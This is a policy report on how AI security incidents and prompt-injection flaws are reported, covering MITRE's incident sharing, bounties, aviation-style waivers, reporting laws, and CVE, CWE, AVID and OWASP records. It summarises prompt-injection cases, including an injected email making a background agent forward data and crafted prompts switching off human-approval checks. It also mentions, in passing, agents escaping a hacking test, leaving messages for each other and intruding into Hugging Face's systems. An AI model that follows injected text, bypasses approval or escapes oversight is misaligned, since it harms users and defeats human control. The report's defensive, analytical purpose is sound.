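The basic problem is that most of the benefit of reporting a failure goes to others. Suppose a report takes its author time and legal advice worth 5 units. The author gains 0.5 from thinking the failure through, and each of 20 peers gains 1 from reading about it. The group gains 20.5 in total, well over the 5 spent, so somebody should write the report. But the author loses 4.5 by doing so, and each peer would lose the same by writing up a failure of its own.

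One solution is to let only contributors read others' reports. A company that contributes then gets its own 0.5 plus 1 for every peer that also contributes.

| Peers who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 0 |

A company gains by contributing only if at least five others do, so the scheme has two stable outcomes. If everybody contributes, any company that leaves gives up 15.5. If nobody contributes, the first company to start loses 4.5, so nobody wants to go first, even though all 21 companies would prefer that everybody contributed. A scheme with six contributors is fragile, because if one leaves, the other five have only four peers each and would do better to leave too.

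The rule also gives companies a reason to submit worthless reports. Suppose a company can write a trivial report for 0.5 that helps nobody, including itself, and still get access. With 20 useful reports to read, it gains 19.5, compared with 15.5 for an honest contributor. This advantage of 4 is the same however many peers are honest, so if nobody checks, companies will eventually stop submitting useful reports. The scheme's operators have to judge the quality of each submission, which costs money and discourages some honest contributors whose reports are borderline.

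### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing works in much the same way. According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), the website opened in September 2024. MITRE announced it on 2 October. An organisation describes an attack or accident in a structured form based on STIX, a standard for exchanging threat data. MITRE receives the report under a data sharing agreement and stores it in a protected database (Liaghati and Baker, 2024). It can then share anonymised data with a trusted group of members.

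According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, organisations get membership of that group in exchange for a submission. MITRE promises only to consider them for membership, which is a weaker incentive. In the invented example, a contributor with only a 50% chance of getting in would need ten contributing peers instead of five before a report was worth writing.

MITRE has tried to make reporting easier and less risky. Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, told IT Brew that the reporting form deliberately had few required fields and that anonymity spared organisations from worrying about their reputation. This should help, since cutting the cost of reporting in the example from 5 to 2 would lower the number of peers needed from five to two.

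Members of the ATLAS community had already been sharing incidents for two years when the scheme began. MITRE also invited organisations to submit successful red-team exercises. These are easier to admit to than a real loss, so they could help a new scheme get started, but anyone counting the records would have to separate them from incidents that harmed someone.

It is unclear whether enough companies now contribute. In late 2024 the dashboard for showing trends was still "notional". *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing as one of four aims for the year. A year later Cunningham and Dotter counted the project's new techniques and case studies, but gave no figure for submitted incidents. MITRE may have good reasons to keep that number private. But a large number would help attract members, and each new member makes the scheme more useful, so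 the missing figure is a mildly bad sign.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, proposes a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI security and lists anonymous sharing, reports of near misses and incentives to take part among the things that still need work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that reporting to the two incident databases it examined was voluntary and came with no incentives.

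Anonymity only works if contributors trust whoever holds the data. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two incidents that damaged trust in CERT, the centre to which companies reported software flaws. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed details of its findings to possible competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software. A single leak of that kind at MITRE could undo years of persuading contributors to report, though neither incident is evidence about MITRE itself.

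Anonymity is also harder to provide when only a few companies could have filed the report. Thousands of wholesalers use email assistants, so a report about Dana's leak could belong to any of them, but a report in which hundreds of agents escape from a test of hacking ability could only come from a handful of developers. Removing names therefore gives the least protection to the companies with the most advanced systems, whose failures others might most want to study.

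### Rewards for finding other people's flaws

People who find flaws in somebody else's product have much less to lose by reporting them. More than half of the records in the Agent Incident Registry came from responsible disclosure or research demonstrations, many of them from a single research site, and fewer than a fifth were safety failures with no attacker. We would expect this from the incentives, since researchers don't need the permission of the company that made the mistake. It could also mean that flaws are more common than failures, or easier for curators to find.

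Publishing a flaw can bring an independent researcher a job offer, a conference talk or consulting work, and it can advertise a security company. LayerX, which reported the AI browser flaw that Knight described, sells security products, so its write-up may have paid for itself if it brought in one or two customers. In the worked example, an author who gains 6 from a report instead of 0.5 would publish it whatever the peers did, even without a members-only scheme.

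Readers can't tell from a publication which of these motives led to it. A researcher who wants safer products and one who wants a better job would both write up the flaw, and most people probably want both. Motives have more effect on what goes unreported. Someone looking for attention has little reason to describe a dull failure, a defence that worked or the tenth example of a known attack, although a developer might learn a good deal from all of them.

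Bounties, which many AI vendors offer, pay the finder directly. In the example, a guaranteed payment of more than 4.5 would make the report worth writing. If the vendor accepts only one report in four, the payment has to be above 18.

That uncertainty is a particular problem for flaws in language models. A researcher may spend a week on a jailbreak and then learn that the vendor considers it out of scope. OpenAI's bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic's is open only to invited researchers. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, accepts reports of flaws in any company's models, which gives researchers another option when a developer isn't interested.

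A bounty gets one vendor a report but doesn't necessarily add to shared knowledge. The vendor pays because it wants to fix its own product. It has no reason to pay for the benefit to other companies, some of which are competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on. A bounty could even reduce sharing if the researcher has to agree to stay silent to collect it. An organisation that cared about the wider benefit could make part of the payment conditional on eventual publication.

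Payment also attracts trivial reports, as it did in the members-only scheme. Apple limited submissions in response, but the limit ended up blocking a report of a serious flaw. AI has made the problem worse because people can now write a plausible but worthless report in minutes, and an expert still has to spend time checking it.

### Companies that report their own failures

These rewards do little for a company whose own system has failed. Dana's employer, for example, would receive no bounty for admitting that its assistant leaked the price list. If it published the story, its customers would learn that competitors may know their discounts, and any customer who wanted to sue would have a summary of the evidence. Most of the benefit would go to others, so outsiders' findings are easier to collect than companies' accounts of their own mistakes.

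Some companies do publish such accounts. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. This doesn't show that large AI companies will admit their failures voluntarily, because the break-in was already public when OpenAI disclosed its role.

By the time OpenAI made its disclosure, another company had already published news of the attack, had thousands of log entries from the intruding agents and was still investigating. OpenAI may have disclosed out of a sense of responsibility, or because it expected the truth to come out, in which case admitting it early would have been less damaging. Its lawyers or customers could also have pressed for disclosure. Any of these motives would have led to an announcement at about the same time.

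The earlier warnings are a slightly better test, because no outsider knew about them. OpenAI published the warnings from May and June only in August, after the intrusion had made the matter public. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard about the message boards. But that is a guess. OpenAI could equally have described the warnings later in a research paper, and companies can't publish every odd test result.

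A more basic problem with drawing conclusions from disclosed cases is that they leave out the companies that kept quiet. To learn what makes companies report, a researcher would need a list of failures that includes unreported ones, perhaps from insurers or a confidential survey of security staff. They could then check whether companies disclose more often when a victim already knows about the failure. Without such a list, more admissions like OpenAI's would still leave the motive unclear.

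### What aviation did about fear of punishment

For 50 years, American aviation has had a scheme through which people can report their own mistakes. After an airline crash in 1974, investigators found that people in the industry weren't sharing what they knew, according to *NASA ASRS reports* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. The FAA asked NASA to run it because it recognised that people wouldn't trust a scheme run by the agency that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.

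The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, cabin crew, maintenance staff and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems. NASA receives the reports, removes identifying details and analyses them. Its analysts include retired air traffic controllers and mechanics, along with active and retired pilots, so they understand how a reported mistake could happen.

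Someone who reports a mistake can also escape punishment for it. NASA lists four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve the serious matters that the law excludes, such as an accident or a crime.
3. The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the past five years.
4. The person sent the report within ten days.

The scheme gives pilots only limited immunity. According to *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, by the law firm Shackelford, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it doesn't impose the penalty. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name still on them.

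The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA says it has more recently received generally more than 10,000 a month, and the total is now over 2.3 million. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records from all its sources. Even allowing for the size of the aviation industry, no AI reporting scheme receives nearly as many reports.

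It is less clear how much of this success comes from the waiver. AOPA reports that pilots often file to get it, which is good evidence that it attracts some reports. Eisenbraun's law review article, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, examines whether immunity was the vital provision. Cabin crew and ground staff also file reports, though many of them presumably have less to fear from an FAA penalty. Confidentiality, habit and trust in the recipient could matter just as much. The growth in reports since 1976 doesn't isolate the waiver's effect either, because there are more flights now and new groups, such as drone crews, have started to report.

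The number of reports also doesn't measure safety. A pilot who files only to avoid a penalty may add one more account of a well-known mistake. NASA encourages reports of events that seem insignificant, on the theory that small problems can reveal a hazard before it causes a crash. That is probably right in aviation, where trained staff read the reports, but 10,000 reports a month would overwhelm the people running a small AI database.

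### Would a waiver work for AI?

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU could improve its reporting rules for AI by following aviation, separating reporting from liability and setting up independent bodies to investigate incidents. *Beyond Training* adds that when the same institution operates, regulates and investigates, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The Hugging Face case gives this some support, because OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outside investigators could examine.

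The waiver would be harder to copy. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear because it controls the licences. Dana's employer doesn't need a licence to use an email assistant. It worries about its customers, its competitors and perhaps a lawsuit, and no regulator can promise that customers won't leave. A law could bar safety reports as evidence in court, but this might make it harder for people whose data leaked to get compensation.

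Aviation's scheme avoids much of that conflict by excluding accidents and mainly covering mistakes that could have ended badly but didn't. An AI scheme with the same limits would produce many more reports of near misses, which current databases lack. But it would not protect a company whose agent had done serious damage, and people who study realized harm most want to collect those cases.

Aviation also lets an individual pilot or mechanic report without asking the airline, whereas AI schemes mostly expect a submission from the organisation, which will want its lawyers and press office to read it first. If an engineer could report confidentially to a trusted outsider, warnings like the one on 27 June might reach somebody with no stake in finishing the test. The engineer would need protection from both the employer and the regulator, and the report would have to leave out trade secrets.

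For people who test other companies' models, the usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. Without one, a researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use and risk being sued or losing the account needed for the work. A good safe harbour would therefore have to protect against both. It would also need clear limits, such as a ban on keeping other people's data, so that a criminal couldn't claim to be doing research.

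*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when they come with safe harbours or other incentives. It also predicts that they will work better for risks that reporters have a shared interest in reducing. That describes criminal attacks on many companies but not a company's own embarrassing mistakes, so voluntary reporting will probably over-represent attacks relative to accidents.

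### Making companies report

If neither rewards nor protection is enough, governments can require reports. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

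These laws target severe events and, in the two American states, a small number of developers. Dana's leak would fall far below California's threshold, and her employer doesn't develop models. The laws could therefore produce good information about rare disasters but almost none about the everyday failures of email assistants.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for downstream users. It cites CISA's web portal, which accepts both kinds of report for cybersecurity incidents, as an existing example. It also advises agencies to review submissions often and change their criteria when new kinds of risk appear. A fixed legal definition of a reportable incident would suit agents poorly, since few lawmakers would have anticipated agents leaving messages for each other.

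A duty to report changes a company's behaviour only if staying silent is risky. In the worked example, a company saves 4.5 by keeping quiet. If the authorities would discover one concealed failure in ten, the fine would have to exceed 45 to make reporting cheaper. Failures with an outside victim, such as Hugging Face, are easier to detect, but they are also the most likely to become public anyway. A reporting duty is most useful when nobody outside the company knows about the failure, but it is also hardest to enforce in those cases.

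Mandatory reporting can also lower the quality of reports. A company required to report has an incentive to have a lawyer write the shortest account that satisfies the rules. Other developers might learn more from a voluntary report that is less legally precise but frank about what went wrong. A report to a government office helps them only if the office passes on enough technical detail for them to look for the same fault in their own systems.

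Even perfectly enforced sharing wouldn't remove all the bad incentives. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, companies that must share still spend less on security than would be best for the group, because each ignores the benefit its spending brings to the others. With AI, a company might wait for someone else to test a new kind of agent and then read the report.

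## LLM flaws in CVE and CWE

A company that wants to keep a vulnerability quiet can't always keep it out of CVE. Once the flaw is public, the company has 72 hours to assign it a CVE number, after which the CVE Program can have someone else do it. The programme had about 327,000 records by the spring of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Almost all of them concern ordinary software. Flaws in language models often lack the version numbers and clear-cut fixes that ordinary software usually has.

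### How the GitLab flaw got its number

CVE-2024-3303 is the prompt injection flaw that exposed private issues in GitLab. A researcher known as joaxcar reported it through HackerOne, which hosts GitLab's bug bounty. According to the record in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, GitLab reserved the CVE number on 4 April 2024 and published the record more than ten months later, on 13 February 2025.

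GitLab could assign the number itself because it is a CNA for its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require every CNA to define its scope, meaning the products or discoveries it covers. The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the number.

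The CNA must first decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. The programme's definition covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and behaviour that allows a breach of security policy. The GitLab flaw fits this definition because it let an attacker read private text, but a chatbot that insults a customer probably doesn't. CNAs must not accept or refuse a case solely because the product uses AI.

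The CNA then decides how many numbers to assign, mostly by looking at the repairs.

| Situation | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws need separate repairs | Two |
| The CNA can't tell whether the repairs are separate | One |
| Several products share the vulnerable code | One for all of them |
| Several products have the same flaw but share no code | One for each product |
| The CNA can't tell whether the products share code | One for each product |

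The number of CVE records is closer to a count of repairs than a count of attacks. For example, Salesforce published four records on 4 November 2025 for prompt flaws in two of its coding products. Each product had one flaw that allowed code injection and another that let an attacker change configuration files, and each flaw had its own repaired version.

GitLab's published record leaves out the wording of the attack and how the fix worked. The HackerOne report and GitLab's own discussion are both private, so another company with a similar assistant can't learn much from the record.

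GitLab also rated the flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer picks a level for each of eight properties, such as how complex the attack is, and a formula turns these levels into a number from 0 to 10. GitLab's choices gave 5.18 points for impact and 1.18 for ease of attack, which add up to 6.4 after rounding up. GitLab's high rating for harm to integrity looks odd, because integrity concerns changes to data and the summary only describes an attacker reading it. If integrity were rated as unharmed, the score would be 4.8. GitLab may have known about something it left out of the summary.

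About six hours after publication, CISA added an assessment. It found no exploitation, considered the attack hard to automate and rated the technical impact as total. The record has not been updated since, so the finding of no exploitation covers only what CISA knew at that point. The US National Vulnerability Database normally adds analysis to CVE records, but it has a backlog.

### The weakness entry it cites

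GitLab's record cites CWE-1427, the weakness entry for input used in LLM prompts. MITRE files CWE-1427 under CWE-77, the older weakness in which software runs an attacker's text as a command.

According to Cisco, anyone can submit a weakness on GitHub, the CWE AI Working Group discusses whether it is in scope, and accepted submissions get a full entry in CWE's format. Two people suggested prompt injection, one in March 2023 and one in August. MITRE used parts of both suggestions in the entry it published in November 2024, about 20 months after the first. If GitLab had published its record in the summer of 2024, it would have had to cite a broader entry.

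The GitLab flaw may not belong under CWE-1427. GitLab's CVSS ratings show that the attack required action by another user, so the attacker probably planted text that the other user's assistant later read. That would make it an indirect injection, and MITRE's guidance suggests that a different entry may suit those better. Other CNAs haven't followed this guidance strictly either, since several records that cite CWE-1427 have "indirect prompt injection" in their titles.

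### Why 29 records is an undercount

CIRCL listed 29 CVE records citing CWE-1427 on 17 November 2026. A copy of MITRE's entry from May listed only seven. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 17 on 23 November, but it seems to have missed some, since it omits an Amazon flaw from August that CIRCL includes. CIRCL's 29 records are fewer than one in 10,000 of all CVE records.

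At least one of the 29 is apparently unrelated to language models. Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, cited CWE-1427 for an installer that could load an attacker's file in place of the correct one. The usual entry for that flaw is CWE-427, so the extra digit is probably a typo.

The errors in the other direction are likely to be much larger, because a CNA that follows MITRE's guidance will file many indirect injections and jailbreaks under other weaknesses. MITRE uses "prompt injection" as the name of an attack, which may or may not result from this weakness, so it never meant the two to match exactly.

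A CNA can also choose a CWE entry based on what the attack led to. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* reproduces one of MITRE's examples, CVE-2023-32786, in which a prompt injection made a service fetch data from an address the attacker chose. That result has its own entry, CWE-918. If the CNA cites only CWE-918, the flaw won't appear in a count for CWE-1427.

Many prompt injections never get a CVE number. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller gives the example of seven flaws in ChatGPT that might leak personal data. He explains that such cases typically go without numbers because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a separate defect that a vendor can patch.

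Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, looked for these flaws another way, using AI models to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The models classed each record as unrelated to AI, about the AI supply chain or about an attack on the AI itself. This could pick up injections filed under the wrong weakness, but not flaws that have no CVE record.

The rise from seven to 29 in six months doesn't show that attacks quadrupled, because the count also depends on who publishes records. VulnCheck, which assigns CVE numbers to flaws in other companies' products, published four of the ten records at the top of CIRCL's list. If VulnCheck published fewer records about agents, the growth might slow noticeably without any product becoming safer.

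### Where CVE works well

OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, had a flaw much like the one in Dana's invented case. According to vuln.today, an attacker could send a message to a connected Gmail account, and a background agent that checked the account every 20 minutes might then forward email or disclose data. OpenHuman asked for the user's approval during a chat but treated background actions as already approved. The record shows that version 0.57.13 fixes the flaw, so users of older versions can tell that they need to update.

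In August 2026, Amazon published two CVE records for its Strands Agents Tools, which let agents do things such as run commands. In both, a crafted prompt could turn off the request for human approval. One flaw was in the tool for system commands and the other was in the tool for Python code. They were fixed separately, in versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.5, so each got its own CVE number.

Repairs like these are made in the application. The attacker's text might still manipulate the model, but the developer can write ordinary code that requires approval regardless of the model's output. A tester can check that code like any other software, and it should give the same result each time.

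CVE can also handle flaws that mix prompt injection with older kinds of mistakes. Lavish, an editor used with AI agents, had a local server that didn't check where requests came from. A malicious website could use the server to read files on the user's computer and queue text for an agent. A single record, CVE-2026-102344, covers the problem and cites CWE-1427 and three conventional weaknesses, and one update fixes it all.

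### Where it strains

Hosted products are hard to document in CVE because the vendor can change them at any time without telling customers. The CVE record for Millie, a chatbot from 1millionbot, lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed, so a customer can't tell from it whether the chatbot is safe.

CVE accepts products without version numbers. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a record with no version details for a continuously updated product. People can learn from such a record that the flaw existed, but administrators can't check their systems against it. Vendors could at least give the date of the fix.

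An application's version number may also not identify the model it uses. A record for Windsurf, a coding tool, lists version 1.10.7 as affected by an injection hidden in a file name. The tester used the model SWE-1, which is named only in the free-text description. A program that compared version numbers would not detect that a customer was using a different model.

Models also behave differently from one run to the next, and CVSS doesn't record how often an attack succeeds. The closest property is attack complexity, which has only two levels, so an attack that works three times in 100 could easily get the same score as one that works 30 times. GitLab published a second prompt injection record in October 2026, CVE-2026-96893, with the same CVSS ratings as the first except that attack complexity is "low" instead of "high". That change alone raises the score from 6.4 to 7.3.

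The same variation makes fixes harder to confirm. Suppose a fix reduces an attack's success rate to 3%, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries the attack 20 times has about a 54% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might report that the flaw is gone. The tester would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

CVE's counting rules are awkward to apply to flaws shared by many models. A jailbreak that works on models trained separately by 12 companies could need 12 CVE numbers, because the models share no code. Each company would normally have the first chance to assign its own number. CNAs can link related records, but no single record would cover the jailbreak itself.

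A flaw in a downloadable model can affect hundreds of products that use it. Those products might all share one CVE number for the flaw if the model's weights, the values it learned in training, count as code. But the flaw would be far more dangerous in a product that lets the model send money than in one that only lets it answer questions.

Many defences only make an attack less likely to work. A CVE record normally lists a version as either affected or unaffected, and neither label fits a filter that reduces the success rate from 40% to 4%. Under CVE rules, a CNA may treat the flaw that remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. For jailbreaks, that could mean a new number for each successful rewording or one number that stays open for years.

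### What the CVE Program has decided about AI

The CVE programme has had an AI Working Group since August 2024, according to Keller. On 1 October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme. The playbook was meant to help companies that release AI products decide when a flaw should get a CVE number. It covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run code hidden inside it.

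The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. The records for OpenHuman, Amazon and Lavish fit this claim but aren't independent evidence for it. If CNAs don't think flaws in models should get CVE numbers, they won't assign any, and the records will only cover applications.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position. A good argument for it is that a model that follows instructions is doing what its developers trained it to do, and the damage it can cause depends on what the application lets it reach. The argument is weaker when the model itself is the product, such as one that people download and run on their own computers. If someone has tampered with such a model to make it misbehave on a secret cue, every application that uses it inherits the problem.

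Keller reports an early suggestion from the group that could help with borderline cases. A prompt injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify for a CVE number, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. This resembles the programme's existing rule that evading detection isn't normally a vulnerability unless the product claims to catch that specific pattern. In Dana's case, a filter's failure to spot the stranger's email wouldn't count, but an assistant that let the stranger obtain a confidential file probably would.

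Board members still wanted clearer guidance on the difference between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They also discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The group had been working on a document for the CVE Board since before the VulnCon security conference in 2025, and the programme had still not settled its position.

By the following summer, the programme had turned its attention to AI that finds vulnerabilities. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online conference on the subject, held on 30 July 2026, according to CVE Program (2026). Participants said that reports had increased tenfold or more, and that many were duplicates or made false claims. A few mentioned prompt attacks as a new risk, but no session was about flaws in AI products. Participants supported more work on data standards and CVE processes but did not clearly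 agree on how far the programme should change.

In a talk relevant to counts like the 29, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry for it. If more CNAs use AI to fill in the CWE field without checking the answer, the totals for individual weaknesses could become less reliable.

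The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which developers of the most advanced models can assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they discover. They must provide reproducible evidence, have a person check each finding and give a complete CWE mapping. They can't assign a number if the product's supplier is already a CNA. Otherwise, they must contact the supplier and wait 72 hours before publishing a record.

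These conditions should limit the flood of bad reports, but they cover AI developers only as finders of software flaws. The pilot has no rules on how those developers should report an instruction that fools their own model, or a jailbreak that works on a competitor's.

### The case for extending CVE and CWE

The strongest argument for extending CVE is that people already use it. Administrators have software that compares CVE records with their installed products, and vendors have staff who handle reports. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counts more than 530 CNAs, including HiddenLayer, which specialises in AI security. Anyone starting a new numbering system would have to persuade the same people to check a second list.

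Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* similarly argues for putting new standards for AI vulnerabilities into trusted frameworks such as CVE. The Lavish record shows one practical benefit. With separate systems, someone would have to split that flaw between two databases or enter it twice, although users need only one update.

The CVE programme could be extended without changing everything, by adding optional fields for the model, the date of testing, the number of attempts and the success rate. CNAs could leave these blank for ordinary software. CWE could add an entry for indirect injection, which would be clearer than telling people that CWE-1427 might be the wrong choice.

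But new fields can't make every AI problem a security vulnerability. If an assistant leaked a file by mistake, with no attacker and perhaps no reproducible defect, getting a CVE number for the leak would be hard. If the programme relaxed its definition enough to include every such mistake, administrators would get many alerts they could do nothing about.

### AVID and the case for separate identifiers

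A separate database can be designed around the kinds of flaw AI systems have. It can include bias and unreliable answers, describe a flaw that affects several models, and accept flaws that have no fix. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, was designed this way, so it is the best test of the idea.

Krawczyk and colleagues explain that AVID sorts risks both by effect and by stage of development. The effects fall into three broad domains: security, which includes stolen models and poisoned data; ethics, which includes bias and misinformation; and performance, which includes accuracy and physical safety. The stages run from understanding the business problem to deploying the finished system. An auditor might start with the effect, while a developer could look up the risks of the stage they are working on.

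AVID also separates vulnerabilities from reports. A vulnerability entry describes a problem, and one or more reports can give examples of it. If a jailbreak affected 12 companies' models, AVID could have one vulnerability entry for the jailbreak and a report for each model, then add another report if a thirteenth model was affected.

A 2025 report in AVID describes a flaw that CVE would almost certainly reject. A model that classifies text as positive or negative gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", with India and Iraq as examples. The flaw involves no break-in or attacker, but it would matter to a company that used the model to sort customer reviews.

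The database has had few entries, however. In a March 2026 paper, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 public vulnerabilities, all from 2022 (13) and 2023 (27). They also found ten reports, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. They reasonably take the two recent reports as a sign that the project is still active, but two reports in more than two years is very little for a field that has grown so fast.

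There are only ten reports for 40 vulnerabilities, so most probably have no report attached. The feature that best suits shared flaws has therefore hardly been used. The bias report also came long after the tweet it describes, which dates from March 2022.

Separate identifiers could still work, despite AVID's record. AVID relies on outside contributors, who get little in return for their effort. The Agent Incident Registry also has its own identifiers, and it grew much larger because a company paid people to search for cases. AVID does show that a sensible taxonomy isn't enough to attract reports, so a new system would need staff to find cases or a rule that makes vendors submit them.

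The two approaches could also work together. CVE is the better place for a flaw in an application that users can update, such as OpenHuman's. Something like AVID is better suited to a bias in a model, or a jailbreak that works on a dozen models. A flaw that belongs in both could have linked records, to help administrators find the update and researchers the wider pattern.

### New scores for agents

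OWASP has proposed a severity score called AIVSS, which would adjust a CVSS score for features of an agent such as its autonomy and access to tools. This is reasonable, because an injection is usually more dangerous in an agent that can send money than in one that can only write summaries. But the GitLab, OpenHuman and Amazon flaws all have CVSS scores and no AIVSS score.

The lack of use of AIVSS is probably not a technical problem. CVE records can hold other assessments alongside CVSS, and CISA already uses this option for its judgements about exploitation and impact. A CNA could presumably publish an AIVSS score the same way. It would first have to decide how autonomous the agent is, and two people could easily disagree about that. Before relying on the score, a company would want to see several people rate the same flaws separately and get similar answers.

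## Upkeep, funding and record quality

A severity score for agents is only useful if somebody calculates it for every new flaw and corrects it when the facts change. Every other field in a security database needs the same upkeep, which takes staff. Some resources on LLM flaws depend on one volunteer's spare time, while the US government funds CVE. More money pays for more checking, but the big databases still have messier records than their age and reputation suggest.

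| Resource | Who may change it | Who checks | Who pays | Pace of change | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer guides on GitHub | The owner; anyone may propose a change | The owner | Nobody; volunteers give their time | Irregular | Wrong identifiers and descriptions |
| OWASP's LLM list | Project volunteers | Project leads and reviewers | Sponsors, plus volunteers' time | Latest edition came after 21 months | Many wrong labels in the incident data |
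| Agent Incident Registry | Its curators | A second reviewer | A company that sells agent security | Data frozen in September 2026 for the paper | 113 records with a debatable role for the agent |
| CVE | The CNA responsible for each record | Mostly the same CNA | The US government | Hundreds of new records a day | Missing software identifiers, inconsistent dates |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST | NIST | The US government | Prompt analysis for priority records only | A backlog since early 2024 |

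### Two volunteer guides

GitHub hosts many guides to LLM security. *Awesome LLMSecOps* (wearetyomsmnv, 2024) lists tools, papers, courses and practice games, mostly with a line on each. *LLM Security 101* (requie, 2026), in the repository LLMSecurityGuide, explains the OWASP risks and describes tools at more length.

An outsider who wants to correct a guide like these normally copies the repository (called forking), edits the copy and asks the owner to accept the change. The owner can accept or refuse without consulting anyone. Both owners invite contributions, but they may not have received any. When an indexing service copied Awesome LLMSecOps in September 2024, five weeks after the repository was created, it had seven stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and no forks. It was probably still one person's work then, though it may have gained contributors since.

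requie describes the other guide as "based on research from 500+ global experts". The guide later credits "500+ global experts" with OWASP's 2025 LLM list, so the number apparently refers to the people who worked on that list. It does not show how many people checked the guide.

The February 2026 edition corrects a serious mistake. Earlier versions listed OWASP's ten agent risks in the wrong order and gave them codes starting with "AAI" instead of "ASI". Anyone who copied a code into a security review could have pointed colleagues to the wrong risk. requie deserves credit for putting the correction at the top of the guide, where people who used the old codes are likely to see it.

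Guides also go out of date when their sources change. The February edition explains OWASP's 2025 LLM list, which OWASP replaced in August. Its readers will find excessive agency in sixth place, although OWASP now ranks it third.

Neither guide helps much in choosing between tools. The requie guide lists how many vulnerability types the scanner DeepTeam covers (more than 40) and how many developers use Promptfoo (more than 30,000), but neither figure measures how many real weaknesses the tool would find. The two guides also give different option names for running the scanner garak, so at least one set of commands probably fails with any given version.

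wearetyomsmnv does include some test results, in a table of 11 prompt-injection detectors. Their scores run from 56.4% to 98.1%, and the top one belongs to Lakera Guard. Lakera also made the benchmark. The company may have tested everyone fairly, but it chose what to test, and the results date from April to July 2024. A reader could use the table to find detectors to try but shouldn't pick one from it.

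### OWASP's members and sponsors

OWASP has about 30,000 members, but far fewer contribute to its lists. Just over 100 people gave input on the agentic list, and about 29 voted on the 2026 LLM list. Most people join an association to learn from it, so the membership figure is a poor guide to how many people have checked a particular entry.

A vote that small also gives a few people a lot of influence. If three of the 29 voters worked for the same security company, its staff would have cast about 10% of the votes and determined roughly 8% of the final ranking. Outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

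Some of the project's sponsors sell AI security products, which gives them a stake in what the lists contain. The public draft and review board for the agentic list gave it some protection against sponsor influence. Contributors from rival companies also have a reason to object if one company tries to promote its own product.

These safeguards work less well against a bias that all the vendors share, since none of them has much reason to object when a risk is exaggerated. OWASP could test for this with little extra work by recording each voter's employer and publishing a second ranking that excludes votes from sponsors' staff. If the two rankings matched, the sponsors' influence would be much less of a worry.

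### How CVE nearly lost its funding

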